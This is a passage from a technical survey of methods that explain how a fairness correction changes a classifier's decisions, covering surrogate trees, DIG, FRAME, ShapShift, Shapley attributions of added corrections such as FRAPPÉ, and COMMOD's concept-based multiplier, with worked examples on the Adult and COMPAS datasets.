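Their own method makes the two trees share tests for as long as possible. Starting from the top, it picks the test that best separates both models' combined predictions. The trees diverge only when one further test would perfectly separate one model's predictions. Each tree then grows its own branches, and wherever a leaf for f overlaps a leaf for g with a different class, the overlap becomes a rule. This joint tree needed 21 rules on average. Its precision was about the same as that of the separate trees,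 but its recall was 23% lower.

Haldar and colleagues also compared the joint tree with a single tree fitted to disagreement labels, as in DeltaXplainer. For each dataset, they took one pair of models with very different accuracies and one pair with similar accuracies. On Adult, the single tree had an F1 score of 0.92 for the first pair and 0.17 for the second. When a fairness correction is tuned to keep f's accuracy, f and the corrected model look more like the second pair.

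They report that the joint tree improved F1 by 90% on average over the single tree. This figure averages the percentage gains from each comparison, and almost two-thirds of it comes from two comparisons on home-equity loans, where F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.19 and from 0.02 to 0.10. The average of the 18 scores was 0.49 for the joint tree and 0.43 for the single tree, and the difference was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. On the home-equity data, marking every applicant as changed would have scored about 0.37 and 0.29, and no method in the comparison clearly beat those scores. *What Changed?*, by Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, introduced one of those methods, which compares models through two sets of rules. The joint tree's main advantage is that it shows what each model predicts in each region.

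That advantage matters in the one fairness correction that Haldar and colleagues examined. An advertising model predicted too many sales to people who did not own their homes, and a bias mitigation method was meant to reduce this. The joint tree showed that for some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, the corrected model predicted sales where the original had not. The correction had made the over-prediction worse for part of the group it was meant to help. A tree fitted to disagreement labels could have picked out the same people, but its rules would not have shown whether the correction added or removed predicted sales.

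### Explaining one person's change

Rules about everyone may be of little use to a loan officer reviewing a single application. Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, propose a method for individual cases called DIG. They designed it for groups of models with similar accuracy, which disagreed on 11% to 29% of cases in their tests. An analyst could apply it to a group that contains only f and g.

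DIG draws lines between nearby training records that the models classify differently or disagree about. It checks whether the models agree at each line's midpoint, then repeats this on the halves until it finds where disagreement starts and stops. For a new applicant, it returns the nearest stretches of disagreement. In Renard and colleagues' example, a bank's model refuses a loan to someone aged 38, and comparable models disagree about applicants between 38 and 40.

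The stretches were accurate, with 83% to 97% of their length in places where the models disagreed. Predicting whether a new case fell into such a place was harder, and F1 ranged from 0.97 on a simple artificial dataset to 0.45 on customer records. All these tests used numerical features only. Categories such as "married" and "divorced" have no halfway point, as two ages do, and features like marital status often act as proxies for sex in fairness problems. Rida and colleagues object that DIG gives no overall picture of where two models differ, which DeltaXplainer is meant to provide.

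### Combining features into rough concepts

Rules built from single features can get long when several features vary together. In FRAME, Krco and colleagues therefore describe affected people with partial least squares, which combines features into a few weighted sums, or components. To separate two sets of people, the method weights each feature in proportion to its covariance with set membership and adds the weighted features to form the first component. It then removes what this component accounts for and builds the next one from the remainder. A linear classifier uses the components to separate the two sets.

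A component works as a rough concept. If marital status, relationship status and education have the largest weights, an analyst might call the component "family situation and schooling". The weights come from the data, but the analyst chooses the name, so it may suggest more than the component contains.

Krco and colleagues used this to compare correction methods on the Adult dataset. They took the women whose predictions changed under only one of two methods, learning fair representations or adversarial debiasing. Using the components, the classifier separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.95, meaning that its scores would correctly order a random pair of women, one from each set, 95% of the time. Marital status, relationship status and education contributed most. For men, they compared learning fair representations with reject option classification, and the AUC was 0.91. Learning fair representations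 tended to change predictions for men from outside the United States and men with higher capital gains.

These values are high, but they measure only how well the components separate people changed by one method from people changed by another. A lender with a single corrected model needs to know how well anyone could pick out the changed people from the whole population. That is likely to be harder, because people just inside and just outside the changed set can be almost identical.

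As the previous section noted, the important features also varied when Krco and colleagues retrained the methods. A finding such as "adversarial debiasing changes predictions for women of a certain marital status" would therefore describe one trained model.

### How much an explanation leaves unexplained

Even a tree that predicts well can explain a change in approval rates poorly. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues demonstrate this for a related problem in *SHAPSHIFT*. They study one model applied to two populations, rather than two models applied to one, and ask why the model's average prediction differs between, say, last year's applicants and this year's.

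ShapShift divides both populations with the same decision tree and looks for two kinds of change. People may have moved between branches, for instance because more applicants now have jobs. Shapley values divide the effect of these movements among the tree's tests. The model's average prediction may also have changed within a leaf, because the people there differ in ways that the tree doesn't capture. The tree can't explain this part, so ShapShift reports it separately as a percentage of the total shift:

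unexplained share = 100 × |effect of changes within leaves| / |total change in the average prediction|

An ordinary surrogate tree tries to put people with the same prediction into the same leaf. Suppose that the model approves 10% of last year's applicants in some leaf and 30% of this year's. The ordinary tree may accept this leaf as mostly refusals, although it conceals a rise of 20 percentage points. Bewley and colleagues instead choose tests that keep the following sum over the leaves small, where P and Q are the two populations:

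Σ (P's share in the leaf + Q's share in the leaf) × |P's average prediction there − Q's average prediction there|

One test used a neural network that predicts diabetes, with people at low and high family risk as the two populations. With ten leaves, the ordinary tree left 73% of the shift unexplained and the purpose-built tree left 8.1%. The gain was smaller on home-equity loans. Across 250 shifts between U.S. states and years, ShapShift left less than 6% unexplained on average.

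The same problem can arise with a fairness correction. Suppose 45 women gain approval. Fifteen are in a leaf of 20 women, and the other 30 are in a leaf of 600. A disagreement tree gives a rule for the first leaf, where most predictions changed, but none for the second, where only 5% did. The rule has a precision of 0.75, but it accounts for only a third of the rise in women's approvals. Readers should also be told about the other two-thirds, which DeltaXplainer's list of rules leaves out.

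### What the rules can't show

All of these methods try to identify which people a correction affected, and precision and recall measure how well they do it. They don't recover the function that turns f into g, because very different functions can change the same predictions. In the toy example, the correction moves every score by 0.7. A different correction could leave most scores alone and reverse the sign only where u is between −1 and 0. DeltaXplainer would return the same rule for both, but if the lender moved the approval threshold, the two corrections would change decisions for different people.

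A surrogate can use features that neither model uses. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own surrogate trees, which pick up correlations in the data. If older applicants tend to have longer credit histories, a tree may produce a rule about age even though f and g respond only to credit history. The rule would identify the right applicants, but it would be wrong to tell them that age affected the decision.

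The reason for a change is harder to determine, because DeltaXplainer works from f, g and a set of records, none of which specifies what the developers trained g to achieve. If a fairness correction and a faulty software update changed the same predictions, the rules would be identical. A lender could get closer to the reason by training another model with g's settings but without the fairness penalty, then fitting a tree to its disagreements with f. Rules that appear in both this tree and the one for g probably describe the effects of retraining in general, while rules that appear only with the penalty are more likely to describe effects of the fairness objective. The lender would need several runs of each kind, because retraining alone changes some predictions. Even then, the comparison would link the penalty to a group of people without showing how training with it led to their new scores.

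## Training the correction as a separate part and explaining that part

A decision tree fitted to the disagreements between f and g only approximates the change and usually misses part of it. Developers can avoid this by keeping the change separate when they build g. They leave f as it is, train a second, usually smaller model, and add its output to f's score. The second model is then the whole difference between f and g, and an analyst can run it and examine its parts as with any other model.

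### A second model that only corrects the first

Begley and colleagues add the correction to the logit, because adding it to a probability could push the result below 0 or above 1:

g(x) = f(x) + t(x)

Here t is the learned term. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a logit into a probability, so the change in a person's probability is

δ(x) = σ(f(x) + t(x)) − σ(f(x))

The same t changes different people's probabilities by different amounts. If t is 0.5, a probability of 50% rises to 62%, while one of 95% rises only to 97%.

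Training changes t and leaves f frozen, so developers can use existing methods for training fair models, such as adversarial debiasing. The term can take the person's features, the sensitive attribute and f's score as inputs, or only some of these. A lender that can't ask applicants for their sex can leave it out, provided the training method allows this. The correction uses only f's output, so f could be a set of handwritten rules or a model the lender can only query over a network.

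### Dividing the gap between groups among the features

If t is a neural network, separating it from f doesn't make it readable. Begley and colleagues explain it with Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds on joining, over every order in which the team could assemble. With n players, and v(C) for what a subset C earns by itself, it is

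φ(i) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over all subsets C that exclude player i. The values of all players add up to what the full team earns minus what an empty team earns.

For a predictive model, the players are the features. The analyst keeps the features in C at the person's own values, fills in the others with values from randomly drawn people, and takes the model's average output as v(C).

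To explain unfairness instead of a single prediction, Begley and colleagues multiply the output by a weight that depends on the person's true group. The weight is 1/P(S = 0) for members of group 0 and −1/P(S = 1) for members of group 1. In an average over everybody, each weight cancels the size of its group, and the features' values Φ(i) add up to

Σ Φ(i) = E[σ(f(x)) | S = 0] − E[σ(f(x)) | S = 1]

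The features' shares add up to the entire gap between the groups' average probabilities, because the gap is zero when every feature is filled in at random. Each share is easy to interpret, since it equals the feature's average ordinary Shapley value in group 0 minus its average in group 1. For equalized odds, the same calculation runs separately among people with the same true outcome.

Shapley values are linear, so a feature's value for the sum of two functions is the sum of its values for each function. Since g's probability is f's probability plus δ, each feature's share of g's gap is its share of f's gap plus its share of the correction's effect.

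The toy example from Zhang and colleagues shows this with logits, where the arithmetic is simpler. In it, f is 0.7u + 0.7r and g is 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, so t is −0.1u − 1.3r + 0.6. Both features are on average one unit higher in group 1, so each feature contributes its weight to the gap (group 1 minus group 0).

| | Share of u | Share of r | Gap in average logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model f | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
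| Correction t | −0.1 | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Corrected model g | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The middle row shows that group membership, r, did nearly all the work.

An analyst could get that middle row by subtraction for any f and g, however the developers trained g. *Delta-Audit* (2025) does something similar for model updates in general, using a measure that takes less computation. It sets one feature at a time to a baseline value and records how far the score drops. Developers therefore don't need to train t separately to get Shapley values of the change. Better reasons to do so are that they can keep t small, choose its inputs, and start from a model that already works.

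### What the correction did on Adult, and what it cost

Begley and colleagues trained a small neural network on the Adult data, froze it, and used adversarial debiasing to train a second network of the same size to correct it. In the original model, marital status contributed the most to accuracy and was also a major contributor to the gap between men and women. The correction somewhat reduced how much sex, marital status and relationship contributed to accuracy, but used these three features to greatly reduce the gap. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features.

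The corrected model therefore reaches parity by balancing opposing effects, as g does in the toy example. These effects can balance on average across a group but not for every individual in it. If g lowers men's scores to offset the advantage they get from being married more often, an unmarried man gets the reduction without the advantage. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a guide to the SHAP software package for Shapley values, describes a similar case in simulated loan data. Two errors in the data push women's predicted risk in opposite directions, leaving no measurable gap overall. One error involves purchases from a particular brand, and women who don't shop there get worse scores than they should.

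The table compares the accuracy of adversarial debiasing when it trains a whole new model and when it trains only an added term. Each figure is the best test accuracy, in percent, among runs whose gap stayed within the limit.

| | Gap at most 0.1 | Gap at most 0.02 | Gap at most 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, new model | 84.65 | 83.18 | 83.15 |
| Adult, added term | 84.74 | 83.14 | 82.96 |
| COMPAS, new model | 75.19 | 74.15 | 74.15 |
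| COMPAS, added term | 74.24 | 73.30 | 72.73 |

On Adult, tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.005 lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points with the added term and by 1.5 with a new model. Begley and colleagues conclude that training only a correction loses no performance. That fits the Adult figures, but on COMPAS the added term was about one point less accurate than a new model at every limit. One point is only about ten people in that test set, and with a different training method (exponentiated gradient reduction) the two approaches stayed within 0.4 points of each other.

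Under strict limits on equalized odds, f with the added term was much more accurate than new models. When the gap on Adult could be at most 0.01, new models gave everyone the same prediction and reached 75.4% accuracy, while f with the added term reached 83.5%. Begley and colleagues think this is because f is already a good solution, so training only has to move a short distance from it. Accuracy also varied less across training settings with the added term, but they didn't measure whether the correction changed the same people's predictions each time.

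### FRAPPÉ: staying close to the original model

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, turn this idea into a general recipe. Their method also adds a term t(x) to f's logit. The term depends on the applicant's ordinary features, so the lender needs the sensitive attribute for training but not for new decisions. Training looks for the t that minimises

average of d(f(x) + t(x), f(x)) + λ · U(f + t)

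The first part measures how far g's outputs are from f's, using a distance d. For yes-or-no predictions, d is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. U is a fairness penalty, which can be taken from any in-processing method that has one, and λ sets its weight.

This objective helps explain why a prediction changed. Its first term is smallest when t is zero everywhere, so only the fairness penalty pushes t away from zero during training. Begley and colleagues' correction, by contrast, also learns from the true outcomes, so it can repair ordinary errors in f, and some of its changes may be unrelated to fairness.

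It may seem that staying close to f is a different goal from predicting well. Ţifrea and colleagues prove that the two goals coincide for generalized linear models, which put a weighted sum of the features through a fixed function. Linear and logistic regression are the usual examples. In linear regression, if f has the smallest possible squared error, then any other linear model g on the same features satisfies

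mean squared error of g = mean squared error of f + mean squared difference between g and f

The error of f is fixed, so making g accurate and keeping it close to f are the same task.

The general proof takes two steps. Write the average prediction loss for weights θ as F(θ) − θ·G, where F is a convex function and G is an average computed from the data. The weights of f, θ₀, minimise this loss, so the gradient of F at θ₀ equals G. The distance between the models is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far F rises above its tangent at θ₀:

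D(θ, θ₀) = F(θ) − F(θ₀) − ∇F(θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

Replacing ∇F(θ₀) with G turns this into the prediction loss, F(θ) − θ·G, plus a constant. The same θ therefore minimizes both when the same fairness penalty is added to each.

A lender that uses a logistic regression model f can retrain it with a fairness penalty, or keep it and train a linear correction t. The best solution is the same either way, and each weight of t is the retrained model's weight minus f's weight. This requires that f was fully trained on the same data and that t uses the same features as f.

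There is no such theorem for neural networks, so Ţifrea and colleagues rely on experiments. On Adult, COMPAS and two education datasets, FRAPPÉ reached nearly the same combinations of accuracy and fairness as the in-processing methods whose penalties it used. A linear t was enough even when f was a three-layer neural network. Producing the whole range of trade-offs for one penalty on Adult took 11.7 minutes, including training f, compared with 85.4 minutes for retraining the full model for each trade-off. The two approaches could reach similar trade-offs by changing different people's predictions, so outside the linear case, an explanation of t applies only to the g that contains it.

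### Why correlations describe the correction poorly

When t is linear, its weights fully describe how the correction moves the logit. However, Ţifrea and colleagues analyzed what t captures using a version with a hidden layer, which has no single weight for each feature. They reported the absolute value of the rank correlation between t's output and each feature, computed separately within each group of the sensitive attribute.

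Within each group, the learned correction correlated with features, most strongly with ones that predict the outcome. These included marital status, age and education on Adult, and the number of prior offences on COMPAS. A correction that depends only on group membership would be constant within each group, so it could not correlate with any feature there. Ţifrea and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that the learned correction uses more than group membership, and they think this helps it reach better trade-offs than corrections that only treat the groups differently.

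The evidence supports the first claim but shows little about what t does with these features. Because the correlations are absolute values, a correction that raises the scores of people with many prior offences looks the same as one that lowers them. They are also computed on ranks, so a term of 0.01 times age gets the same correlation as a term of 10 times age. A correction that helps both the youngest and the oldest applicants could have no correlation with age. If t uses only marital status, it will still correlate with age, because older people are more likely to have married.

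The toy example shows how misleading the result can be. Within each group, t = −0.1u − 1.3r + 0.6 depends only on u, so its absolute rank correlation with u is 1. Yet u accounts for only 0.1 of the 1.4 points by which the correction closes the gap. The rescaled g from the first section makes the same decisions, but it gives t = 0.7 − 1.4r, which is constant within each group and so has no relationship with u there.

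### Blending the original model with a simple one

In work that builds directly on FRAPPÉ, Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, also keep f frozen, but they mix its probability with that of a much simpler model, h:

g's probability = α · f's probability + (1 − α) · h's probability

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting f's probability from both sides shows that this is also an added correction:

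change in probability = (1 − α) · (h's probability − f's probability)

The simple model uses one or two features. Zhao and Ng choose the smallest set that keeps h's own gap between the groups below a fixed limit, and among sets of that size they take the one that predicts best. On Adult, this selected only years of education, and on COMPAS, only the degree of the criminal charge.

Unlike FRAPPÉ, this design guarantees a lender that the corrected probability lies between f's and h's, so g can reverse a decision only if h's prediction falls on the other side of the decision threshold. On Adult, this means that h predicts a low income, from years of education alone, for everyone who loses a favourable prediction. Many people with little education keep their prediction, so education alone doesn't determine whose prediction changes. If α is the same for everyone, though, f's score and years of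 education together determine each corrected prediction.

Zhao and Ng also tested a version in which α depends on all of a person's features, which loses that simplicity. Their plots of how the weights vary between people showed differences between groups in some cases, but they treat the plots as illustrations, not as evidence of how the model handles each group. On Adult, neither their method nor FRAPPÉ was consistently better. On credit-card data, their method kept more accuracy at similar or smaller gaps. They also warn that a feature like education can still be a proxy for sex or race.

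### The choice of how to fill in absent features

Because g is exactly f plus t, t accounts for the whole change in score for every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the training data. No surrogate tree can guarantee this. The guarantee does not extend to how an analyst divides t among features.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that applying Shapley values to a model requires a rule for handling absent features. The model needs a value for every feature, and there are several ways to supply the missing ones. Begley and colleagues copy them from another randomly chosen person. This can create impossible people, such as a woman whose relationship status is "husband", and t's output for them then affects the explanation. The main alternative is to draw values that fit with the known features. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025)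 notes that this produces more realistic cases but can give credit to features that the model doesn't use.

The rescaled correction 0.7 − 1.4r ignores u and equals −0.7 for a member of group 1. Random filling attributes all of it to r. With two equally large groups, the expected correction is 0 before any feature is known. If this person's u is so high that 80% of people with the same value belong to group 1, then under realistic filling, knowing u alone moves the expected correction to 0.7 − 1.4 × 0.8 = −0.42. Realistic filling attributes half of this change, −0.21, to u, which is 30% of the correction even though u has no effect on it, and attributes the other −0.49 of the correction to r.

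Each answer adds up to −0.7. The explanations of f, the correction and g also add up under either rule, as long as the analyst uses the same rule for all three, so checking the sums can't show which rule is right.

Two papers reach opposite conclusions about marital status in the Adult data. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) tests five rules for dividing the gap. Under most of them, marital status puts men at a disadvantage, while age and working hours put women at a disadvantage. In Begley and colleagues' original model, marital status widened the gap in men's favour. The disagreement may partly reflect the treatment of absent features, which *Shapley meets Rawls* drops instead of filling in, but the two papers also use different models and measure the gap differently.

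Even a well-chosen rule doesn't show why a gap exists. In another of SHAP's simulations, women's incomes are under-reported, and the Shapley values correctly attribute the gap in predicted risk to reported income. They would do the same if women really earned less. The right correction differs between these cases, because only in the first could the lender fix the problem by collecting better data.

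### Changed scores and changed decisions

A decision changes only when t and f have opposite signs and t is larger in magnitude. If t is 0.5 for three applicants whose original logits f are −2, −0.3 and 0.8, only the second applicant's decision changes. An average over all three mostly describes changes to the logit that left the decision the same.

FRAPPÉ's training objective has the same limitation. It keeps scores close to f's but doesn't necessarily keep the number of changed decisions small. Changing a person's logit from 0.05 to −0.05 reverses the decision, and changing it from 3 to 2 does not, yet the KL divergence is about 25 times as large for the second change.

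The gap that Begley and colleagues divide among the features is also a gap in average probabilities, which can close while the gap in decisions remains. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on U.S. employment data with a penalty on the gap in averages. Men and women then had nearly the same average probability, but the distributions of their probabilities still differed, so the gap in decisions depended on the decision threshold.

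*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a more extreme example. Two features are coin flips worth 0 or 1, the score is the first minus the second, and a person's group depends on whether the two match. Each feature's Shapley values have the same distribution in both groups, so each feature's share of the gap is zero. But everyone whose flips match scores 0, while the others score 1 or −1. A lender that approves only positive scores would approve half of the group whose flips differ and nobody in the other group.

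Using decisions instead of probabilities in the formula would partly solve this, and the formula's derivation doesn't require probabilities. The features' shares then add up to the gap in approval rates and, by subtraction, the shares for the correction add up to the change in that gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues already divide gaps in approval and error rates this way for single models. Gains and losses within the same group would still cancel out, so the lender would also need the list of changed cases.

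All of these explanations use the dataset's columns, and Begley and colleagues' charts for Adult show twelve. An analyst who wants concepts could add the shares of marital status and relationship and call the total "family situation". The total would be exact, but these two features have opposite effects in the corrected model, so much of their influence would cancel out.

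## COMMOD: learning the correction through concepts

COMMOD builds concepts into the correction, so nobody has to assemble them from columns afterwards. Like FRAPPÉ, it leaves f frozen and trains a small second model to correct it. This model combines the columns into a few concepts and computes one number for each person from them. COMMOD then multiplies f's logit by that number, so the person's prediction changes if the number is negative.

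### The problem COMMOD addresses

Di Gennaro and colleagues call the task controlled model debiasing. Given f, the developer looks for a model g that solves this problem:

maximise the accuracy of g

subject to: fairness of g ≥ τ, and share of predictions changed ≤ p

The floor τ might be a p-rule of 0.8, and the cap p might be 0.05, which allows changes for at most 5% of people. For equalized odds, where a smaller gap is better, the floor becomes a ceiling on the gap. (The published formula reads "min Acc", which would mean looking for the least accurate model. This must be a slip, because the training objective penalises wrong predictions and the paper's proofs minimise an error rate.)

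If p is 0, g has to make the same decisions as f. If p is 1, the cap has no effect and the problem is ordinary fair training. For values in between, the floor and the cap can conflict. On the Adult test set, parity requires changing the decisions for at least about 930 people, or 5.7%, so no model satisfies both a p-rule of 1 and a cap of 3%.

Di Gennaro and colleagues also derive the ideal solution for a developer who knows everyone's group and the true probabilities. Let η(x) be the probability that a person's true outcome is the favourable one. The ideal g accepts the person when

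η(x) + μ · P(S = 1 | x) + ν · (1 if f accepts x, otherwise 0)

is above a fixed cutoff. The weight μ raises or lowers the bar for one group, and ν favours people whom f already accepts. If ν is 0.1 and someone f refused needs a probability above 0.55, then someone f accepted from the same group stays accepted down to 0.45. The cap on changes therefore protects existing decisions, and the ones that change are those closest to the bar. (The printed formula attaches the fairness weight to f's decision and the weight for changes to the group, the reverse of what the proof's own steps give.)

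Nobody can compute this ideal, because the true probabilities are unknown. COMMOD is a practical substitute that, like FRAPPÉ, needs S only during training. Its interpretability comes entirely from the form of the correction, since neither the constraints nor the ideal solution involves interpretability.

### Multiplying f's logit

The corrected logit is

g(x) = r(x) · f(x)

where r(x) is the learned number, or multiplier. If r is 1, the score stays the same. If it is above 1, the prediction becomes more confident, and if it is between 0 and 1, less confident. A negative r moves the score to the other side of zero, so the predicted class changes exactly when r(x) < 0, apart from ties at a score of exactly 0. With r = −1, for instance, a probability of 80% becomes 20%.

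This rule requires a decision threshold of 0.5. Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose probability of repaying is above 80%, which is a logit of 1.39. An applicant with a logit of 2 has a probability of 88% and gets the loan. If r is 0.5, the logit falls to 1 and the probability to 73%, so the lender rejects the applicant even though r is positive. The lender could restore the rule by measuring scores from its own threshold, which means multiplying f(x) − 1.39 by r and adding 1.39 back.

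The multiplier comes from *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, a 2024 workshop paper by the same four researchers and Xavier Renard. There, a neural network with two hidden layers computed r, and the researchers then fitted a decision tree to describe whose predictions had changed. COMMOD replaces that network with one that people can interpret directly.

### From columns to concepts to the multiplier

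The new network has two layers. The first turns a person's d columns into k concepts, and the second turns the concepts into the multiplier:

C_i(x) = w_i1 · x_1 + … + w_id · x_d, for each concept i from 1 to k

r(x) = b + v_1 · C_1(x) + … + v_k · C_k(x)

Each concept is a weighted sum of columns, and r is a weighted sum of concepts plus a constant b. Training sets all the weights, and the developer chooses the number of concepts, k. In their main experiments, Di Gennaro and colleagues used two concepts for a dataset of law students and five for COMPAS. A concept's value isn't limited to the range between 0 and 1, and a concept has no name until somebody looks at its weights and suggests one.

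Koh and colleagues' x-ray model predicts the grade from the concepts alone, whereas COMMOD applies the bottleneck only to the correction. In COMMOD, f still uses every column as it did before, and the multiplier is computed from the concepts alone. The concepts therefore describe how g differs from f, and they may have little to do with how either model makes most of its decisions.

Learning concepts from tabular data is fairly new. Research had mostly dealt with images and graphs when *TabCBM* introduced networks that learn concepts from tables, with or without labelled examples. Di Gennaro and colleagues use penalties similar to those in *TabCBM* to keep concepts simple and distinct, but make both layers linear so that the sign of a weight shows whether a concept or a column raises or lowers the multiplier.

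Substituting the first formula into the second gives each column j a single combined weight:

v_1 · w_1j + … + v_k · w_kj

r is therefore one weighted sum of the columns plus a constant, however many concepts there are. A network with one concept can compute every multiplier that a network with five can. Extra concepts only sort the columns into groups, which may make the correction easier to read.

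The published description of the two layers doesn't mention a constant, but the 2024 paper includes one in its own linear version of r. The constant, b, matters when the columns are standardised to average zero, because the average multiplier then equals b. Without it, the average would be 0, although most people should have a multiplier near 1.

### A worked example

Suppose f predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the favourable prediction is that they won't. Training has produced two simple concepts. One is a, the defendant's age in standard deviations above or below the average, and the other is q, which is 1 for defendants facing a particular charge and 0 for everyone else. Assume that the constant is 1 and the multiplier is

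r = 1 − 0.8a + 0.5q

| Age a | Charge q | f's logit | r | g's logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.12 | favourable to unfavourable |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.12 | unfavourable to favourable |
| 1.5 | 0 | 3.0 | −0.2 | −0.60 | favourable to unfavourable |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | stays favourable |
| −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.08 | stays favourable |

The weights show where predictions change. The weight on age is negative, so r falls with age and older defendants are closer to a change. The weight on the charge is positive, which moves defendants who have it further from a change. Predictions change exactly when r < 0, which means when a is above 1.25 for defendants without the charge and above 1.875 for defendants with it. This rule covers every changed prediction, so no surrogate tree is needed.

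The direction of a change depends on the sign of f's logit, so the weights alone don't show who gains and who loses. The defendants in the first two rows have the same age, charge status and multiplier, but one loses a favourable prediction and the other gains one. It would be wrong to tell either of them that the correction "helps older defendants" or that it "hurts older defendants". Explaining an individual change requires f as well as r.

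The size of the move also depends on f, because g(x) − f(x) = (r(x) − 1) · f(x). With r = −0.2, a logit of 0.6 moves by 0.72 and a logit of 3.0 moves by 3.6. The defendant with a logit of 3.0 goes from a 95% chance of not reoffending under f to a 35% chance under g, and from the highest score to the lowest among the three defendants with that multiplier. The correction reverses the ranking among people with the same negative multiplier. A court or lender that uses the scores to set priorities, and not just for yes-or-no decisions, would need to know this.

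### What reversing a region does to the groups

Because r is a weighted sum, the people with a negative multiplier all lie on one side of a flat boundary in feature space. On that side, g reverses every decision f made, so if f accepted 20% of a group there, g accepts 80% of it. The gap in acceptance rates between two groups in that region stays the same size but now favors the other group.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and f accepts 300 from the disadvantaged group and 600 from the other, so the p-rule is 0.50. The multiplier is negative for 100 people in each group, and g reverses f's decisions for them. Among these people, f accepts 20 from the disadvantaged group and 80 from the other, while g accepts 80 from the disadvantaged group and 20 from the other. The totals become 360 and 540, which raises the p-rule to 0.67.

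Of the 200 changes, 160 narrow the gap between the groups and 40 widen it. Using all 200 to accept people from the disadvantaged group would have raised the p-rule to 0.83. Reversing every decision in a region is therefore an inefficient use of a limited number of changes, unless f made nearly the same decision for everyone from a given group in that region. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' tests, COMMOD still usually made fewer changes than its competitors at similar accuracy and fairness.

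In this example, the weights identify older defendants without the charge, but they don't show why reversing decisions for these people makes the model fairer. The reason is that f accepted one group far more often than the other in that region. An analyst could report those two acceptance rates next to the concept weights, but the rates would have to come from f's decisions because they can't be worked out from r.

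### Adding compared with multiplying

FRAPPÉ would correct the same predictions by adding a number to the logit. Adding −0.72 has the same effect as the multiplier on the first defendant, but a very different effect on the other two.

| f's logit | Multiplied by −0.2 | With −0.72 added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| −0.6 | 0.12 | −1.32 |
| 3.0 | −0.60 | 2.28 |

The added term changes only the first prediction. The defendant who already had an unfavourable prediction keeps it with a worse score, and the defendant with a very favourable score keeps a favourable prediction, with a score of 2.28, or a probability of 91%. Defendants who get the same added term have their scores shifted by the same amount, so their ranking relative to each other stays the same.

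The two kinds of correction therefore give different information on their own. The sign of an added term shows whether the correction raised or lowered someone's score, which makes it more useful to a lender that wants to know which kinds of applicants the correction favours. It doesn't show whether the decision changed. A lender can get that from the sign of a multiplier and list the files to re-check, but would still not know the direction of each change. With f's score as well, a lender can use either kind of correction to work out whether a decision changed and in which direction.

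In principle, either form can be rewritten as the other. Multiplying f by r is the same as adding (r − 1) · f, and adding t to f is the same as multiplying it by 1 + t/f wherever f isn't zero. But a simple formula in one form is usually complicated in the other, so the choice of form matters when the correction must be linear.

In group 0 of the toy example from Zhang and colleagues, f's logit is 0.7u and the correction adds 0.7. This only moves the decision threshold from u = 0 to u = −1, which changes the prediction for everyone in between. As a multiplier, the correction is 1 + 1/u, which is negative only between −1 and 0. A linear multiplier can cross zero only once as u increases, so if it is negative between −1 and 0, it must also be negative for everyone below −1 or for everyone above 0. COMMOD therefore can't reproduce this correction.

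A similar problem affects people near f's decision boundary. If two applicants have almost identical features but one is just above the boundary and the other just below, a linear r gives them almost the same multiplier, so g generally keeps both decisions or reverses both. Adding 0.1 to f's logit instead could approve the applicant just below and leave the other approved. This kind of change reduces accuracy the least, and the ideal solution described earlier favours it. An appendix to the COMMOD paper allows r to take f's logit as an extra input, but this doesn't solve the problem while r stays linear. If r = 1 + 0.5f, for example, r is negative only for logits below −2, so g reverses f's most confident refusals and keeps the uncertain ones.

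Ţifrea and colleagues chose addition because it suits common statistical models. In their summary of FRAPPÉ, Zhao and Ng write the added term as a weighted sum of the same features that f uses. If f is a logistic regression, g is then one too. Multiplying two weighted sums produces squares and products of features, so COMMOD's g is a more complicated model. The proof that FRAPPÉ matches retraining from scratch for common statistical models doesn't apply to COMMOD. Addition also works when the output is a quantity with no threshold, such as an insurance price, where a multiplier's sign has no comparable meaning.

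### How training chooses the weights

Training can't easily handle hard limits on fairness and on the number of changes, so Di Gennaro and colleagues turn the limits into penalties. The network for r minimises the average over the training records of

L_Y − λ_fair · L_S + λ_ratio · (r(x) − 1)² + λ_concepts · (L_diversity + L_sparsity)

Each λ is a weight that the developer sets.

**Accuracy.** L_Y is the cross-entropy between g's prediction and the true outcome, which is large when g is confident and wrong. It pushes r up where f was right and down where f was wrong, so some changes may correct f's ordinary mistakes and be unrelated to fairness. If f is a logistic regression, for example, g can use products of features that f couldn't, so r may move away from 1 even when λ_fair is 0. FRAPPÉ avoids this ambiguity, and a developer using COMMOD could check for such changes by training once with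 λ_fair set to 0.

**Fairness.** L_S is the loss of an adversary trained to predict S from g's logit, as in Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing. The formula subtracts this loss, so training favours multipliers that make S harder for the adversary to predict.

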